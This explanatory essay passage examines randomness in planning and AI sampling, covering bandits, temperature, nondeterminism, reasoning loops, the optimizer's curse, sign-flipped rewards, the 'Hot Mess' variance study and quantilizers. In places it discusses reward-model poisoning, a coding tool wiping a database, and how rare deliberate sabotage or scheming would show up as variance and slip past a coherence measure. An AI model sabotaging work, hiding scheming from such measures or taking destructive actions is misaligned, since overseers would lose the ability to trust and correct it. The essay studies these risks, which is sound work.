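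In the simplest method, she plays the machine with the better average 90% of the time and otherwise picks a machine at random. Half of the random picks go to B, so she wastes 5% of her plays even after she has worked out which machine is better.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores less as evidence accumulates. For each machine, the player works out how probable every payout rate is given the results so far. She then uses these probabilities to draw one rate at random for each machine, and plays the machine with the higher draw. If she started with no opinion about the payout rates and has seen 6 wins in 10 on A and 4 in 10 on B, she plays B about 20% of the time. After 60 wins in 100 on A and 40 in 100 on B, she plays B about once in 500 times.

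The upper-confidence rule uses no randomness. The player gives each machine the score

average + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of plays so far and n is the number on that machine, and plays the machine with the higher score. After 60 wins in 100 on A and 20 in 50 on B, the scores are 0.92 and 0.85, so she plays A. If A keeps paying at the same rate, its bonus shrinks while B's slowly grows, and after about 56 more plays she tries B again.

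| Rule | Random? | Plays on the worse machine in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice on 10% of plays | Yes | 5% of all plays |
| Upper-confidence rule | No | About 115 more for every tenfold increase in total plays |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | About 28 more for every tenfold increase |
| Refined upper-confidence rule | No | About 28 more for every tenfold increase |

The refined rule, which Aurélien Garivier and Olivier Cappé analysed in 2011, calculates more exactly how far each machine's true rate could plausibly be from its average. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule that works well for all such machines can improve on the rate in the last two rows. So in the long run, the best deterministic rule wastes no more plays than the best random one.

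Thompson sampling has a practical advantage when the player must choose many plays before seeing any results. A deterministic rule would send all of them to the same machine, while Thompson sampling spreads them out. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had this problem because it ran several simulations at once. Its designers solved it without randomness by temporarily counting each unfinished simulation as a loss, so that the others tended to follow different moves.

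### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every possible next token a score, and a separate step uses the scores to pick one. In the usual method, the probability of each token is proportional to

exp(score / temperature).

The temperature works much as it does in simulated annealing, except that it normally stays the same throughout. Suppose the candidates are "left", "right" and "back", with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

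| Temperature | "left" | "right" | "back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this should, in theory, make the output deterministic.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at each step, can miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose "left" has a probability of 60% and three equally likely continuations, while "right" has a probability of 40% and one continuation. Greedy decoding picks "left" and produces a phrase with a probability of 20%, although the phrase that starts with "right" has a probability of 40%. A deterministic program can avoid this mistake by keeping several unfinished phrases and comparing them later.

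### Different answers at temperature zero

In practice, a language model at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same question. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City.

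The variation starts with rounding. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of addition therefore affects the result, and a computer that serves many users changes the order according to how many requests it is processing together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch of requests. The user sees variation largely because other people's requests change the batch in which her question is processed.

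*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that such a tiny difference can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly equal, and the two answers may then diverge. The size of the effect depends on the model's confidence. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models and kinds of hardware and found that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, but those close to 0 or 1 showed almost no variation.

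These differences can affect whether an answer is right. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites Jiayi Yuan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that batch size, hardware and arithmetic precision changed the accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding. For one model, accuracy varied by up to 9%.

He and colleagues removed the variation by rewriting the basic operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test, their improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, the software that companies use to run models has begun to adopt the approach. An engineer who wants repeatable answers above temperature zero also has to fix the seed of the random number generator.

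*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference, saying in its subtitle that such inference "kills" and that variability is the heartbeat of artificial cognition. But people can still sample varied answers by changing the seed when the arithmetic is repeatable. Repeatability removes only variation that nobody chose, which is mostly confined to near-ties between tokens.

### Going round in circles

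Reasoning models are language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Their providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), this is meant to encourage the models to explore other lines of reasoning and to keep them from repeating themselves endlessly. The recommendation looks like evidence that a planner needs randomness, and *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) asks whether good reasoning models need it.

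In one study, several freely available models answered problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, 20 times each at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times. Every reasoning model looped at low temperatures, and the loops largely disappeared at higher ones. The amount of looping also depended on the model. In one family, 76% of the answers from the model with 1.5 billion weights looped at low temperature, compared with 37% from the model with 32 billion.

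Pipis and colleagues compared a small model with the larger teacher model that had produced its training examples. With greedy decoding, the small model looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. They also took one of the small model's attempts just before it began to loop and had the teacher continue it, still with greedy decoding. The teacher made substantial progress and didn't loop, which suggests that greedy decoding alone doesn't cause loops.

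Small networks were trained on an artificial maze to see how imperfect learning causes loops. The start of the maze leads to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. In the training walks, the walker at the junction took the right path 50% of the time, one of the wrong paths 20% of the time, and went back to the start 30% of the time. The right path was too hard for the network to recognise. If the network can't tell the paths apart, it has to divide the remaining 70% evenly among all five, or 14% each. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely move, so a greedy network keeps going back.

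Raising the temperature to 1 increased the success rate from near zero to 72%, because randomness got the network out of the loop. But randomness didn't help it learn which path to take, and its walks still averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner would have needed about 25.

In a second version of the maze, the example walks chose among the five paths with equal probability and returned to the start after each wrong one. The network learned this almost perfectly but slightly preferred some paths, and tended to prefer the same ones each time it returned. With greedy decoding, it kept repeating those paths and reached the goal only 44% of the time. When it sampled at temperatures above zero, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

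Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks so that they slightly favoured paths the walker hadn't tried yet. A network trained on these walks learned to avoid failed attempts. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal every time and never repeated a path. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that noise was making up for something a deterministic planner could do better. But the experiment used small networks in a very simple maze, and Pipis and colleagues don't claim that the same change would fix large reasoning models.

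Loops can also become harder to leave the longer they last. According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), each repetition makes the next one more likely, and greedy decoding has no second candidate to switch to. In the maze, one endless loop per 1,000 training examples was enough to make the network's probability of going back rise towards 1 as a loop continued.

Temperature may matter much less for ordinary language models. Matthew Renze reported in 2024 that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 did not significantly affect how well several models answered multiple-choice questions.

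### Fifty tries at one problem

Sampling is most useful when a planner can make several attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem each time it samples an answer. The chance that at least one of 50 independent answers is right is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If greedy decoding gives a wrong answer, asking 50 times gives the same wrong answer 50 times.

The 5% has to be the model's chance of solving that particular problem on each try. A model that always solves 5% of problems and never solves the others also has an average success rate of 5%, but it will solve only 5% of the problems even with 50 tries at each. Real collections of problems lie between these two cases. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model fix bugs in real software and used automatic tests to recognise successful fixes. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one try each and 56% with 250.

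The 50 answers have to differ, but they don't have to come from fresh random draws. As with the fixed list of coin tosses, a programmer can reuse the same 50 seeds for every problem and expect about the same success rate.

She can also vary the question on purpose and have the model answer each version greedily, for instance by asking it to try algebra, then a diagram, then a proof by contradiction. Suppose there are 20 possible methods, only one works, and sampling picks each with equal probability. Twenty random answers include the right method 64% of the time, because some methods come up more than once. Twenty prompts that each name a different method will always include it if the model follows them.

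Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou showed in 2024 that a program can create variety without new prompts or random sampling. Their program started one answer from each of the ten most likely first tokens and continued each answer by always adding the most likely next token. It then chose among the answers by how much more probability the model gave each final result than the alternatives. For one model, this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 10% to about 25%.

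The planner needs a way to recognise the right answer, however the answers are generated. Suppose a check always accepts right answers but also accepts 1% of wrong ones, and the planner uses the first answer that passes. If the model is right 5% of the time, that answer is right 84% of the time. If the check accepts 10% of wrong answers, the figure drops to 34%, and generating more answers doesn't improve it. A majority vote doesn't help either if one particular wrong answer comes up 30% of the time, because a larger sample only makes that answer more certain to win. Mathematics and programming suit repeated sampling because a proof checker or a set of tests can reject most mistakes. Without such a check, sampling mainly gives the planner a larger and more varied set of wrong answers to choose from.

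A planner that can make many attempts therefore needs varied proposals and a reliable way to choose among them. Random sampling provides variety with little effort, since the programmer only has to change the seed. To get variety by writing 20 useful prompts instead, she would have to know 20 methods worth trying.

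## Whether noise could produce actions against the goal

If a planner needs noise to aim precisely, the same noise may sometimes produce a plan that works against the goal. This is less serious when the noise enters early in planning, because later stages can catch the errors it causes.

### Bad ideas and bad scores

Noise in proposing plans does the least damage, because a planner can think of a terrible plan and reject it. Suppose 10% of a planner's proposals are good, 1% are harmful and the rest are useless. Its check passes every good plan, no useless plans and one harmful plan in 1,000. If the planner carries out the first plan that passes, that plan will be harmful about one time in 10,000. If noise doubled the share of harmful proposals, this would rise to about one time in 5,000. This protection depends on checking plans before acting on them, as Arie and colleagues' robot did while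 its arms were still. A courier who can test a route only by riding it doesn't have this protection.

The check may also miss some bad plans. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous but gets the highest possible score. A planner that considers 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of finding it, and one that considers a million has a 63% chance. A planner that considers every possible plan in order is certain to find and choose it. The danger grows with the size of the search, so taking the randomness out of the proposals wouldn't remove it.

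Noise in evaluation is more troublesome. A planner that picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick one whose score was too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth 0, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is overrated by that much on average. With 100 equally good plans, the average overrating is about 2.5.

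If all the plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest score, though on average the result will fall short of that score. This disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007. Noisy scores do harm when they lead the planner to choose a worse plan over a better one. Suppose the courier knows that her usual route is worth 0. She also considers 100 unfamiliar routes, each really worth −2, and scores them with the same standard error of 1. There is a 90% chance that at least one of them will score above 0 and lead her to choose a worse route. If she had considered only ten, the chance would have been 21%.

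Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each score using general knowledge about similar options. Suppose the courier knows that unfamiliar routes are worth −2 on average and that their true values vary about as much as her errors do. Her best estimate for a route is then halfway between −2 and its score, so she should switch only if a route scores above 2. If all 100 routes were in fact worth −2, this rule would cut her chance of picking one from 90% to 0.3%.

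She could also score every route 25 times and take the average. If the errors were independent, this would cut the error in each score to a fifth, and the winner among 100 equal routes would be overrated by 0.5 instead of 2.5. Averaging wouldn't help if the errors came from an outdated map, because they would be the same every time. A deterministic planner with such a map suffers from the optimizer's curse too.

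### Bad choices and slips

Noise in choosing can select a bad plan even when every score is right. Suppose a planner has one plan worth +10 and another worth −10, and picks between them by the temperature rule that language models use to pick words. It picks the bad plan with probability

1/(1 + exp(20/temperature)).

The probability of choosing a given bad plan over a good one is 12% at a temperature of 10 and about 0.005% at a temperature of 2. But a planner will usually have many more bad plans than good ones to choose from, and their small probabilities add up.

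| Temperature | Chance of a bad plan: one good, one bad | One good, 1,000 bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.0000002% | 0.0002% |

Repetition also makes a bad choice more likely. With one good and one bad plan and a temperature of 2, a planner that makes 10,000 such choices has a 36% chance of picking the bad plan at least once. A designer who wants varied choices can avoid this by having the planner discard every plan with a negative score before it draws. The planner can then choose among the remaining plans with any amount of randomness.

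When a planner acts, no later stage can catch its errors. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the planner has a 63% chance of making at least one over 10,000 steps. The consequences depend on whether it can recover. A courier who misses a turn, for example, can ride round the block. If the planner notices and repairs 99% of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired one over those steps falls to about 1%.

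### Missing the target and hitting its opposite

The argument for noisy search starts from the premise that few plans hit a precise target. This premise is also a reason not to worry that noise will produce plans that achieve an opposite goal, because that goal can be a precise target too, and random plans would then almost never hit it.

Noise also has no consistent direction. Suppose a plan contains 20 decisions and noise independently reverses each with a probability of one in ten. On average it reverses two, which may well spoil the plan. The chance that it reverses all 20, and so turns the plan into its opposite, is one in 10²⁰.

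Noise can still do damage, because damage doesn't require precision. The courier can lose the parcel almost anywhere, even though she can deliver it at only one address. If half of all random changes to a program would stop it from working, stopping it is a 1-bit target. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems often fail in ways that seem random and serve no goal, and cites a news report of a coding tool that wiped out a software company's database.

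Some damage is also permanent. A planner that wastes one day in 10,000 is still very good, but one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of doing something irreversible has a 31% chance of doing so within ten years. Because precise targets are rare, noise is very unlikely to oppose the goal competently, but that rarity gives little protection against accidents.

### A reversed sign

A systematic error, one that goes in the same direction every time, can make a planner competently pursue the opposite of its goal. Suppose a mistake in a program reverses the sign of every score. The search works as well as before, but it now looks for the worst plan. With the two plans worth +10 and −10, it picks the one worth −10 88% of the time at a temperature of 10 and 99.995% at a temperature of 2. Reducing the noise therefore makes a planner more dangerous if it has the wrong goal, although it makes a planner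 with the right goal safer.

Something like this happened at OpenAI. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how the company trained a language model on people's judgements of which of four texts was best. One task was to continue a text in a positive tone. The model received a reward for text that people would like and a penalty for straying too far from its original way of writing, which kept its English natural. Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to write natural English that people would rate badly. OpenAI had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when the training had finished. OpenAI suggested that letting any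 rater stop the training could have prevented this.

The company called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Fluent text that is as bad as possible makes up a tiny share of all possible strings, so random errors would practically never have produced it. The bug only had to change signs, because the training process then steered the model toward bad output. If the sign had been chosen at random at every step, with even odds, the updates would have tended to cancel and the model would have learned little. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum writer who had thought outcomes worse than death extremely improbable took this case as a reason to reconsider.

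A single random event could also permanently reverse a sign, for example through a fault in the memory that stores the goal. Noise is most dangerous when it permanently changes the goal itself. But even if planning needed noise, the noise wouldn't have to affect the goal. A planner can draw its proposals at random and still keep several copies of its goal and compare them before each search.

The difference between scattered and systematic errors also matters when a system learns its goal from people. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe reversed judgements as ubiquitous in the data that companies collect for this purpose. A majority vote over many labels of the same example would remove occasional, independent reversals. However, Xu and colleagues model the chance of a reversal as depending on the example, and a vote doesn't help where most people make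 the same mistake.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a more thorough reversal in a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. After training on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject area, with the harmful answer marked as the better one, the model's preferences reversed in seven other areas as well. Narrow training of any kind brought the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, but only the harmful examples moved the harmful answers to the side that gets positive scores. The reversal depended on what the examples taught and didn't require a bug in the code.

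### How consistently do language models fail?

Hägele and colleagues tried to measure how far the errors of language models are systematic and how far they vary from one attempt to the next. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and the variance is how much single results scatter around that average. Suppose a model writes the same program 30 times and 27 of the versions pass a test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.9, which is 0.1 below the target. The squared bias is therefore 0.01, and the variance is 0.09. Variance makes up 90% of the error, a share the researchers call "error-incoherence". If only three versions pass, the variance is still 0.09 but the squared bias is 0.81, so the share falls to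 10%.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were among the leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The questions covered science, general knowledge, bugs in real software and attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would mind being disconnected. In one such case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. (The researchers chose the example because its variance was among the highest.)

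In all these settings, the share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. It was also higher in longer attempts at a question than in shorter attempts at the same one, although both were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, the share was lower for larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose with size, but the researchers describe that trend as noisy.

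When the researchers averaged the probabilities that o4-mini gave in several attempts at a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, up to the 32 they tried, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging would also reduce independent errors in the courier's scores. The researchers point out that a system acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't go back and try again.

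In their summary for a wider audience, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that competently pursue a badly chosen goal because people trained them to.

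In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum writer called RobertM objects that the measure gives the share of error due to variance, but not the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfect, yet it counts as extremely incoherent by this measure. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also sees no reason to expect that a very capable system would fail to pursue goals against people's interests just because variance made up a high share of its error.

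The arithmetic of the software tests supports this objection. For a single test that a program either passes or fails, the share of variance always equals the pass rate, as in the examples with 27 and three passes. If a model deliberately sabotaged one program in 1,000, always in the same way, its failures on that test would count as 99.9% variance. So on such tests, a high share shows that failures are rare, but not whether they serve a purpose.

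The researchers answered in the comments on RobertM's post. They conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, admitted that parts of their summary were sloppy, and revised it. But they maintained that a high share of variance is much better than a low one, since a model's unintended goals would then differ between runs and over time. They wrote that a secretly scheming model would consistently achieve the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. That is true if the model schemes in most runs, but rare scheming would show up mainly as variance.

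*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link with long reasoning. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can justify more. Longer attempts would then produce a wider range of answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

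The variance in this study also has sources other than noise. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers changed the worked examples that came before the question, so part of the variance is the model's response to different inputs. In another experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. But these networks always chose their highest-scoring output, and their results varied only because the researchers started them from 4,096 different points. Variance can therefore make up a large share of a fully deterministic planner's error, and switching off random sampling wouldn't necessarily make a planner reliable.

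### Choosing at random for safety

Randomness can also protect against a wrong goal. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner of this kind in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her "quantilizer" starts from a baseline that gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top share q of the baseline. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10%.

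The score may leave out something that matters. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the baseline, and one causes a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. The score doesn't include this harm, and the disastrous plan happens to score highest.

| Rule | Plans it may pick | Chance of disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-scoring 100 | 1% | 10 |
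| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best-scoring 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Always the highest score | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

In general, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the baseline. To prove this, let b(a) be the baseline probability of action a, and let h(a) be its harm, which is unknown but never negative. The quantilizer never picks an action outside the top share. Inside it, the baseline probabilities add up to q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1. The quantilizer therefore picks any action with a probability of at most b(a)/q, and

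expected harm ≤ sum of (b(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the baseline.

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee gets a better expected score. A rule that gave any action a probability above b(a)/q would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action, so every action must stay at or below this limit. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within these limits by raising the best action to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A comment on *Explained simply* calls this theorem the important part of the work. It also mentions a simpler method that is almost as good, which is to draw N actions from the baseline and take the best. The planner can only choose an action it has drawn, so each action's probability is at most N × b(a), and the expected harm is at most N times that of the baseline.

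The random draw here serves much the same purpose as dice in rock-paper-scissors, and a pseudorandom draw would again be enough. By the averaging proof, someone who could say how likely each plan was to be disastrous would do at least as well with a fixed choice. The quantilizer is for people who can't say this and fear that the harmful plans are concentrated among those with the highest scores. The draw doesn't help to find good plans, because it comes after the planner has scored and ranked its options.

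The guarantee depends on how safe the baseline is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but raises the questions of where a trusted heap would come from and how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve results, but it also raises the risk, possibly until there is a sudden failure. According to Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019), the method relies on the assumption that people who specify a goal may forget some possible failures but won't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the baseline comes from people who often make a mistake that the score ignores, a quantilizer may make it up to 1/q times as often.

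A quantilizer might also build, or hand control to, a planner that always picks the highest-scoring option. MIRI argues that it will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the baseline. But *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers among other decision-makers, so moderating the search may not remove the tendency to seek power.

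MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. Suppose a planner makes 20 decisions in a row and picks from the top tenth of actions each time. It can make each action up to ten times as likely as under the baseline, so the limit on its expected harm over the whole sequence is 10²⁰ times the baseline's, which offers no protection. If it instead picked once from the top tenth of complete plans for all 20 decisions, the limit would be ten times the baseline's, but the planner would be far less selective.

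The method loses this precision because choosing from the top share q adds only log₂(1/q) bits of precision to the baseline's own. If the courier's baseline is a random route and only one of the 4,096 is fast enough, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the best 41 and finds the fast one 2.4% of the time. To find it every time, she would have to set q to 1/4,096 and accept up to 4,096 times the baseline's expected harm. For a target that required 100 bits of precision, the limit would be about 10³⁰ times. The method does much better with a baseline that already contains knowledge. If experienced couriers take the fast route on 5% of mornings, a quantilizer that starts from their habits can take it every morning with at most 20 times their expected harm.
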